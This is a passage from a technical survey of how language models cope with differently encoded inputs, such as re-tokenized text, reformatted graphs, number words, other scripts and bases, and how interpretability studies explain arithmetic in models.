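4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word that the model is about to write.

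No single head in the first layer produces an accurate count. Five first-layer heads together account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, although a linear probe can still predict the count with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.985. Unlike a straight line, the curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large activations. It also makes the comparison in the third stage possible. An attention head can rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely.

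Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the six-dimensional representation of the count with the average for a different count, which changed the model's prediction about the line break. Deleting the representation had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. These results show that the model uses the count, although the researchers didn't work out how it combines the widths of several earlier lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the task with open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

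The mechanism also has a predictable weakness. In files that list changes to code, the characters @@ separate a header from the text after it, so a character count may need to restart there. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to @@, which disrupted the prediction of a new line. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried in the same places, most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols common in code, such as >> and ||.

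## Whether a skill carries over when the same input is written differently

Most experiments on encoding train a separate model for each way of writing the input. Some instead take one trained model and change only how its input is written. If the answers stay correct, the skill has carried over to the new form.

A skill can carry over to a new form of input in two ways. The model may convert the input back to a familiar form, as a person might turn XIV + IX into 14 + 9 before adding. Or it may use a procedure that doesn't depend on the form, as when someone counts the edges of a graph, whatever the nodes are called. Conversion fails when the model can't recover the familiar form, so helping it with that step should improve its answers. A form-independent procedure doesn't need that step, so changing the form should make little difference.

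### The same text in other tokens

A tokenizer may encode "cat" as one token by default, but its vocabulary usually also allows "c" and "at", or three single letters. These non-canonical segmentations almost never appear in a language model's training.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They cut the prompts of 20 benchmarks into random smaller pieces or into single characters and left the models unchanged. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept:

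| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 93.4% and 90.8%, come from the most robust model. The percentages of the original score retained also overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. When its input was split into single characters, OLMo-2 kept 42% of its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, but its accuracy was 32.4%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

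Some unfamiliar segmentations worked better than the canonical one. Llama-3.1-8B normally splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, accuracy on ten-digit additions and subtractions rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Singh and Strouse had found a similar effect using commas, but commas add tokens. Here both segmentations use four tokens per number, so the gain must come from where the splits fall. Llama's training data presumably included right-aligned groups in numbers written with commas, which may make this segmentation closer to that data than random pieces are.

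Single characters helped on some other tasks. Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters, and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of code.

### What instruction tuning adds

Base models, which have had only pretraining, mostly wrote nonsense after a character-level prompt. One reply began "I aam glade tio hear", although it went on to address the question. At most 32% of the base models' words were among the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses.

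Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways to find out what mattered in this training. With the usual chat format, 79% of the words in its output were common English words, and a plain question-and-answer layout also worked. The share fell to 7% when they joined instruction and response without any markers. It was 18% when they kept the markers but split ordinary responses in two and used the first part as the "instruction". Apparently the model has to learn to answer a separate message instead of continuing it.

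The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were about equally good at repeating a word split into unusual tokens (90.8% and 92.0%). Neither could reliably tell such a word from a real misspelling (48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions take the unusual tokens for typing errors, which the base model imitates and the tuned model ignores. This would explain why base models fail even though they recognise the words. However, scores near chance could also mean that the misspelling test was too hard. The repetition test is better evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model responds more than what it understands.

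### How models rebuild words from letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the missing words inside three instruction-tuned models. A model that reads g, a and s never receives the embedding of the token "gas". At every layer and every letter, the researchers compared the activation with the embeddings of the whole vocabulary and listed the five best matches. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it appeared anywhere in a layer's lists. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a simpler science test, with recovery taken from the best layer:

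| Model | Accuracy, canonical tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Canonical tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing them. From a chosen layer onwards, they subtracted the component of the activations along each canonical token's direction at the positions of its letters. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, but hardly at all when they started late, apparently because the model had already used the words by then. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable early on, but removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy.

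A second intervention stopped the letters of a word from attending to one another. This lowered accuracy when it began in the early layers, and blocking only the first five layers reduced recovery. Yang and colleagues' block also stops each letter from attending to itself, which may explain part of both drops.

For these question-answering tasks, the evidence favours conversion, in which the models rebuild familiar words and work with those instead of reasoning over letters. This evidence would be stronger if the main experiments had also removed unrelated directions of the same size. The letters remain useful after conversion, since Llama-3.1-8B counted them better when it received them as separate tokens.

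Recovery alone doesn't make a model robust. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Mistral-7B's recovery was broadly comparable to Qwen's, yet its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing. Within a model family, though, larger models both recovered more words in early layers and lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5's loss on ARC-Easy shrank from 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 2.3 points with 7 billion. Yang and colleagues found no single architectural feature that explains the differences between families.

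### Other languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizers give it many whole-word tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages on six tasks. With random segmentations, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3-8B 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 23.8%. With single-character tokens, the losses were 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0%, respectively.

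Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many tokens. This fits the conversion account, since the model has no single familiar embedding to rebuild for a word without its own token. But in a test that used the models' activations to match sentences with their translations, well-resourced European languages lost the most, although they also started with the highest scores.

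Most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only segmentations within 5% of the canonical length, so longer sequences don't explain most of the loss. They left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, which makes the character-level version close to Qwen's usual input.

Ghosh and Jyothi recommend fine-tuning on many segmentations of the same text as a remedy. They tried this with English science questions and tested the model in all the languages:

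| Training | Canonical | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies in varied segmentations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Accuracy rose for every kind of input, but training on identical copies produced more than half of the same gain. The relative loss from random segmentation was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after training on varied copies. The method therefore improved the model's accuracy without making it much less sensitive to tokenization.

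### The same graph with other names, orders and formats

A graph offers more freedom than a string, because even the characters can change while the graph stays the same. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Serialization*, separated three factors:

| Factor | What changes | Does it change the work needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Node labels | Which number each node has | No |
| Structure and order | Edge list, adjacency list or matrix, and the order of the entries | Yes |
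| Format | Plain text, JSON or code for a graph library | No |

The experiments covered six models and 49 tasks, with 100 graphs per task, in more than 1.5 million runs. Two of the models were general Qwen2.5 models. Another two, called G1, were the same Qwen2.5 models after fine-tuning on graph problems written as plain-text edge lists. The last two were OpenAI's larger gpt-oss models.

Fine-tuning seemed to make the models less sensitive to node labels by one measure and more sensitive by another. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes of each graph in ten random ways, the fine-tuned G1's numerical answers varied less than Qwen's, but the renumbering reduced G1's accuracy more.

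A task on bipartite graphs shows how the accuracy loss can arise. In these graphs, the nodes form two groups and every edge runs between the groups. The benchmark always numbered one group from 1 to *x* and the other from *x* + 1 upwards. A model can therefore learn to put low numbers on one side and high numbers on the other, mostly ignoring the edges. This shortcut raises its score on the original graphs but fails if the nodes are renumbered so that the groups are, say, 1, 4, 6 and 2, 3, 5.

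Fine-tuning can reduce variation by making the model more accurate, without teaching it that node labels are arbitrary, because a model that gives the right number every time doesn't vary at all. Herbst and colleagues found that variation mostly fell as accuracy rose. On some of the hardest tasks, however, G1's answers became more consistent with no meaningful gain in accuracy, so consistency isn't evidence of a sound procedure.

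Fine-tuning clearly increased sensitivity to structure and order. Shuffling an edge list hurt G1 most, probably because it scatters each node's neighbours. Shuffling an adjacency list, which keeps them together, did much less harm. Listing every edge in both directions hurt edge counting most, as expected if the model counts entries. Podstawski's models did better with adjacency lists than with edge lists, but they were tested on the same format they had been trained on. G1 had been trained on edge lists, and switching it to adjacency lists lowered its accuracy on several tasks.

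Format had a similar effect. G1-7B scored highest with its training format on 28 of the 49 tasks, while the general Qwen model of the same size did best with JSON on 24. The standard deviation of a task's accuracy across four formats was typically about 10 percentage points for G1 and about 6 for Qwen. Much of G1's variation came from one code format that all the models handled badly.

Much of what fine-tuning added to G1 was tied to one way of writing graphs, so its results support neither route to robustness. The largest gpt-oss model's accuracy varied much less across formats, at 88% in three of the four. It can reason at length before it answers, so it may first rewrite the graph in a convenient order or use a procedure that works for any order, but we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

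Models also struggle to recognize when two descriptions represent the same graph. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026), language models were strongly biased towards calling two graphs different, even when one was a relabelled copy of the other. Telling them that node names don't matter helped only a little. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) adds a separate graph encoder to a language model, which made it more robust to new labels and edge orders. That robustness comes from the change in architecture rather than from anything the language model learned from text.

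### The same sum in digits and words

Naganna and colleagues found that equations, code and word problems share a late stage of computation, but they always wrote the numbers as digits. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also varied how the numbers were written. They tested 13 base models on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, after showing them one solved example in the same format.

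For each format, they also estimated which feed-forward units mattered most. They compared each problem with a version in which plus and minus had changed places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They then estimated how far swapping one unit's activation between the two would shift the model from one answer to the other. The top 1% of units formed the circuit for that format. The last column of the table converts their average overlap scores into shares of the circuit:

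| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Units shared with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | – |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | About 25% |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | About 14% |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | About 13% |

Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. Models with more overlap between digits and English did better in English (a correlation of 0.75), and they more often solved problems that engaged the digit circuit more. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit was barely active, but an active circuit did not guarantee a correct answer.

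Low overlap could result from failure as well as cause it, because a model that can't read Italian number words will activate other units. de Varda and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of individual problems with Llama-3.1-8B, using problem sets on which it got 80% right in every format. The circuit from any one format still predicted success in every other format. They also copied the digit circuit's activations from each problem into its sign-flipped version. The copied activations restored more of the model's original preference on problems it had solved correctly. This suggests that correct answers in words depend on units that also handle digits, but not that activating those units would correct a wrong answer.

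A shared circuit could mean that the model first converts number words into something its digit circuitry can use, or that it uses a procedure that never depended on digits. The large drop in accuracy is evidence against the skill being fully independent of how numbers are written, but de Varda and colleagues point out that shared units don't reveal which algorithm they carry out.

### Scientific notation and other scripts

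A model can partly convert numbers in different notations to a common form and still fail to compare them. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two such numbers is larger, for example 5.7 × 10<sup>2</sup> or 580. Seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two of them nearly always chose the second number. GPT-4.1 reached 94%. When both numbers were in the same notation, models made no errors.

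Linear probes on the open models picked the larger number correctly in 93% to 99% of cases, so the models' internal representations contained the information needed for the comparison. A single probe trained on both notations could also recover the size of numbers in both. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, which suggests that the models store size somewhat differently in each. Fine-tuning on the comparison task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Their earlier errors evidently came more from failing to use these representations reliably than from lacking them.

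Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, similarly found that large models could usually convert numerals from other scripts into ordinary digits when asked, but didn't reliably apply that conversion when calculating. They wrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Devanagari, in which 1729 is १७२९. The four models they tested could translate 77% to 92% of test numbers into ordinary digits, but their accuracy on arithmetic dropped by 66% to 87% on average.

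Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. The most effective help was a table matching each unfamiliar digit with its ordinary equivalent, used in a prompt in the script's own language. This supports the idea that these models succeed by converting the digits to ordinary ones. But in the researchers' regression, the table's benefit was less than half the penalty for Perso-Arabic, the script with the smallest penalty. Translating just the operator word, such as "plus", also improved accuracy, so part of the difficulty came from mixing two languages in one problem, which a digit table doesn't address.

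### Other number bases

A new script only renames the digits, but a new base also changes the rule for carrying. In base 7, a model can add 66 and 50 in two ways:

- **By conversion:** 66 is 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, and 50 is 5 × 7 = 35. Their sum is 83, or 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6, which is 146 in base 7.
- **Directly:** 6 + 0 = 6. Then 6 + 5 = 11, which is one seven and 4, so the model writes 4 and carries 1. The result is again 146.

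Sample responses in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) include both direct calculation and conversion between bases. Direct calculation can still involve a small conversion, as in one response that first finds that 6 + 5 is 11 in base 10. In an example from *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), LLaDA-8B multiplies 6 by 7 in base 8 by computing 42 in base 10 and converting it to 52.

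*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight reasoning models do arithmetic in base 7. The problems used numbers of up to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at every problem. All the base-10 additions had at least one correct answer, but on average 40% of the base-7 multiplications had none.

Many failures came from unreliable execution. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, far more than guessing could achieve. But it never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 14% to 84% on six-digit multiplications.

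The responses show that models can use either route in base 7, but not which one they use more often or more accurately. Liu and colleagues scored only the answers, and a model may not rely on the steps it writes. Testing longer numbers should help to distinguish the routes. Converting ten-digit numbers requires powers of 7 up to 40,353,607, while adding them directly involves the same 98 column cases as at any other length. If models mostly convert, their accuracy should fall much faster with length in base 7 than in base 10, and the attempts that add directly should lose less accuracy.

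## What encoding means for interpretability findings

The evidence about how models do base-7 arithmetic came from their answers and written steps. Researchers have studied ordinary addition by looking inside pretrained models, and by 2025 they had five accounts of how a model adds 347 and 231. Nearly all of the evidence for these accounts comes from models that receive each number as a single token.

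### Five accounts of addition

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on short questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the answer, 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2, which selects every even number. In Fourier terms, the first kind of layer produces waves with long periods across the number scores, and the second kind produces waves with short periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

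Filtering waves out of the model's layers tested whether it needed both the long and the short ones. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing the long waves from the attention layers or the short waves from the feed-forward layers left accuracy above 98%.

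Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combine the same ingredients in a single shape. They describe the activation for a number *a* with nine terms:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one period, these terms would trace a helix, moving along a line while going round a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by rotating one operand's helix by the other, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

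Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving the model a problem with a different first operand and inserting their nine-term description of the original operand. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 on average. Inserting the full activation raised it by 8.3, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two operands. A network that averages the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm, can also produce a helix for the sum, so finding that helix doesn't show that the model uses the Clock algorithm.

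Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and found what they call a "bag of heuristics". One neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result has a certain remainder mod 5. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each add a little to the score of 158.

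About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to do arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a heuristic. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that heuristic covers, and by less on other problems.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) is more about how models store numbers than how they add them. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. Levy and Geva trained probes that place each digit of a number on its own circle. The probes recovered every base-10 digit for 91% of numbers up to 2,000 in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, they succeeded no more than about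 20% of the time.

Levy and Geva then rotated one digit's circle by half a turn while Llama solved problems such as 375 + 0. Rotating the tens digit's circle should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers were close to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces two parallel paths for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit. This resembles the division between long and short waves in GPT-2 XL. Levy and Geva list Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models with a token for each number up to 999, so Haiku probably has such tokens too. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

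The other four studies used open models:

| Source | Main model | Numbers with one token | Problems | What the interventions support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features* | GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | Up to 520 | Operands up to 260 | The model needs both long and short waves |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Up to 361 | Operands up to 99 | The helix holds most of what the model uses about an operand |
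| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Up to 999 | Operands and results that fit in one token | Heuristic neurons matter most for the problems they cover |
| Levy and Geva | Llama 3 8B | Up to 999 | *x* + 0, with *x* up to 999 | Digit circles have some effect on the answer |

### How much of the disagreement comes from tokens

Tokenization can't explain why Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix where Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and closely related versions of Llama, and both used only numbers that fit in a single token. They differ mainly in how they describe a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues sort neurons by the problems that activate them, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fit waves to the neurons' activity. A neuron that responds to every result that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is a heuristic in the first description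 and a wave with period 5 in the second.

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be a range detector, or it could respond periodically with period 100. A periodic neuron would also respond to results between 50 and 80, so sums of two-digit numbers are enough to distinguish the two.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the model's errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a Clock algorithm with noisy angles would make errors too.

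On two-digit numbers, a noise-free helix would pass Levy and Geva's probe test even if the model had no separate representation of the tens digit. The circle for the units digit is the helix's circle with period 10, and a probe can read the tens digit from the helix's circle with period 100. For example, 47 is at 144° on the circle for the tens digit, four tenths of the way round, and at 169.2° on the circle with period 100. The difference between the two angles ranges from 0° to 32.4°, depending on the units digit. A linear probe can rotate the circle to remove the average difference of 16.2°, which leaves an error of at most 16.2°. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the nearest digit is always correct.

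The range of operands may matter more than how they are tokenized. In GPT-J, the largest component of the number representations jumps at 100, which suggests the model stores three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. An explanation based on two-digit operands may not hold for three-digit ones.

Tokenization matters more for how widely these accounts apply. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions might differ for models that split numbers into single digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect one such model, Gemma 2 9B, to need additional algorithms to combine the digits.

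Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, come closest to testing the same circuit under different tokenizations. They looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to the digits in one column of a sum, and then moved those neurons' activations from one problem to another. Moving the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. These are the shares of additions in which the model switched to the predicted answer:

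| Model with whole-number tokens | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

None of these sums had a carry. When the researchers moved in activations from a problem with a carry, the digit usually changed without the carry reaching the next column. The model therefore seems to handle carries elsewhere.

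The digit neurons also overlap with the bag of heuristics. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results among the units neurons, and one for results between 900 and 999 among the hundreds neurons.

Gemma 2 9B looked different at the equals sign. The hundreds group made up 70% to 90% of the neurons in each of the later layers. The tens group was large in four layers and then shrank, and there was no units group. Moving the hundreds group raised the probability of the predicted digit by about 90 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that this result is nearly trivial, because moving the group replaces most of the feed-forward activations.

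They conclude that digit-specific circuits exist regardless of tokenization. The Gemma results support a weaker claim, because at the equals sign Gemma only has to output the hundreds digit. It could use a different set of neurons for the tens digit, or reuse the same set for whichever digit comes next. Gemma also differs from the other models in architecture and training data, so tokenization is only one possible cause of the difference.

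The same problem affects the probes in *The Lookahead Limitation*, where Baeumel and colleagues recovered all the answer digits from Llama 3 but mainly the leading digit from Gemma and Mistral. In later experiments with small models, they varied only the tokens and did not intervene on activations. None of these studies trained the same model with two number tokenizations and ran the same intervention on both versions.

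### Periodic spikes without readable remainders

Some of the evidence for Fourier features comes from spectra, which measure how strongly the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on vary with each period. Fu and colleagues, a group that includes all four people who wrote the 2024 paper on Fourier features, found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers, Mamba, and two older methods that assign a fixed vector to each word, GloVe and FastText.

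The spikes appeared even when the researchers used no model and replaced each embedding with the number's frequency in the training text. One likely reason is that people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than nearby numbers.

A theorem in the paper explains how embeddings can have a spike without separating the remainders. Each last digit has an average embedding, taken over the numbers ending in that digit. The total strength of the spectrum at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on how far apart these ten averages are. If they are all equal, the strength is zero, and Fu and colleagues state that no linear probe can then beat chance.

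This claim is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the one-dimensional embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, but classifying negative embeddings as even and positive ones as odd is right for four of the six numbers. The claim holds for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe they trained, because training gives it weights of zero when the averages are equal.

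The second half of the theorem says that a strong component doesn't guarantee a successful probe. In the researchers' example, each number sits on a line at

5 × (last digit) + *B* × (the number formed by the other digits)

With *B* = 0.03, the numbers 7, 17 and 997 are at 35, 35.03 and 37.97, and the numbers ending in 8 start at 40, so nine cuts separate the ten last-digit groups. With *B* = 31, the numbers 3, 7, 13, 17, 23 and 27 are at 15, 35, 46, 66, 77 and 97, so the groups alternate along the line. The average positions for consecutive last digits are 5 apart in both cases, so the period-10 component is equally strong. But a linear probe can divide the line into only ten stretches, so with *B* = 31 its accuracy is barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

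This happened in an LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on the same text as their transformer. Its period-10 component was strong, but the embeddings varied so much within each group that the measure of separation between groups was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer, raised the LSTM's score from about 0 to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit, on the scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The transformer scored 96 and 85.

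They also changed what the transformer could learn from its training text. The spikes survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

| Change in training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers visible at a time | 77 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45 |
| Context of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged with those from other documents | 29 |
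| Numbers replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

Separable remainders therefore come from learning which words and numbers occur together, while the spikes need only the frequencies. When two of these models were fine-tuned on addition, the one trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one trained on random numbers. The remainders may not be the only reason, because the second model also lacked everything else that context reveals about numbers.

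These results weaken claims based only on spectra. The 2024 paper relied on spectra and error patterns alone to argue that GPT-J and Phi-2 use Fourier features when prompted with examples. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found causal evidence for GPT-J. The filtering experiments on GPT-2 XL don't have this weakness, because they changed the model's answers.

All the pretraining runs used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so they don't show how digit tokens would affect the result. A model with digit tokens has no embedding for 347, so the researchers would have to analyse its later activations instead.

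This kind of analysis can mislead, because the tokens may already contain the quantity being probed for. Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers of Llama models on numbers up to 999,999, and the probes scored 88 to 92 for remainders mod 1000. Llama splits every six-digit number into two three-digit tokens, such as 123456 into 123 and 456, so the last token is already the remainder. Nine in ten numbers in the range have six digits.

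### Intermediate values that the answer does not use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a transformer uses the values that probes can find in it. Their models receive a number *N* below 1,000, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a position *D*, with each digit as its own token. They have to write the digit of *N* at that position in base *B*, which is

⌊*N*/*B*<sup>*D*</sup>⌋ mod *B*

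For *N* = 347, *B* = 10 and *D* = 1, the formula divides 347 by 10, rounds 34.7 down to 34 and takes 34 mod 10, which gives 4. Three ten-layer models averaged 99.8% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

The probes suggested that the models follow the formula. At the token that gives *D*, they recovered *B*<sup>*D*</sup> almost perfectly in the earliest layer and, two layers later, explained 96% of the variance in the rounded quotient (34 in the example). The final answer became readable late, at the positions where the model writes it.

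The score for the quotient is less impressive than it sounds. When *D* is 0, the quotient is *N*, which is usually far larger than the other quotients. In base 16, a probe that got only these cases right and guessed one small constant for the rest would explain more than 99% of the variance.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the information that the answer positions could read from the token for *D* with information from another problem, and left everything else unchanged. If the answer positions read the quotient from this token, then swapping in the information from a problem with *N* = 862 should give them 86 and change the digit they write from 4 to 6. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in *N* or only in *B*. When they differed only in *D*, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The answer positions therefore read the value of *D* from this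 token and did not use the quotient.

Another test blocked the same connection layer by layer. Blocking it in the two earliest layers reduced accuracy to 73%. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when it was blocked in the last six, even though the quotient was still readable in those layers. A search for the connections the models need found that *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reach the answer positions separately.

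Some of the intermediate values were almost as easy to read from untrained networks as from trained ones. Darade and Thorat suggest that the architecture, the tokens and the choice of examples can make a value readable before the network has learned anything. They didn't work out what happens at the answer positions, so the models may still compute the quotient there. Their result rules out one method that the probe results had made plausible, in a small model trained on a single task.

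### Structures that recur

Despite these problems, some findings recur across models and encodings. Levy and Geva could read decimal digits about equally well from Llama, which uses whole-number tokens, and Mistral, which uses digit tokens. Fu and colleagues could read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from eight pretrained models with different architectures and tokenizers, ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

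The same mechanism can also work on inputs written in different ways. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and converts 14 to February. It doesn't add mod 12, even though the names of the months lie on a circle in its activations. For every task they tested, the model uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18, which form separate groups for the different periods.

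Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same research, reports that changing these circles changed the month. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, so the result doesn't establish how much the model normally relies on them.

Much of what these language models have in common is a way of representing numbers, which different procedures can share. The models also all learned from text that uses base 10. In models that learned only addition, the periods changed with the number base, so the agreement may reflect a shared notation more than a general tendency of transformers. The evidence from months is stronger in this respect, because the model used decimal periods for a task that repeats every twelve months, but it comes from one model with one tokenizer.

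### What a claim about transformers needs

A paper that makes a claim about "how transformers add" should state which operands the experiment covered and how the model reads and writes numbers. Few of the surveyed papers on numerical reasoning did this. Encoding also matters for claims about other tasks. Studies of modular arithmetic found that models used rotations when symbols had fixed meanings, but copying and cancelling when the meanings changed in every sequence.

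Researchers can vary the input encoding without training a new model. Llama's vocabulary contains single digits, so they could split 347 into 3, 4 and 7 and again copy the activations of the units neurons from one problem to another. If the answer still changed from 578 to 573, the mechanism would not depend on whole-number input tokens. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model rarely saw numbers split this way in training.

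To vary the output tokens as well, researchers need models trained with different tokenizers. They could follow the design of Hugging Face's pair of models, one of which groups digits from the left and the other from the right. Several training runs per tokenizer would help separate the tokenizer's effect from chance.

The interventions also need controls, such as moving random sets of neurons of the same size, and any probes need to be compared with probes of an untrained network. In a model with digit tokens, researchers would have to repeat the intervention before each answer digit, because the model may not compute the units digit until it has to write it.
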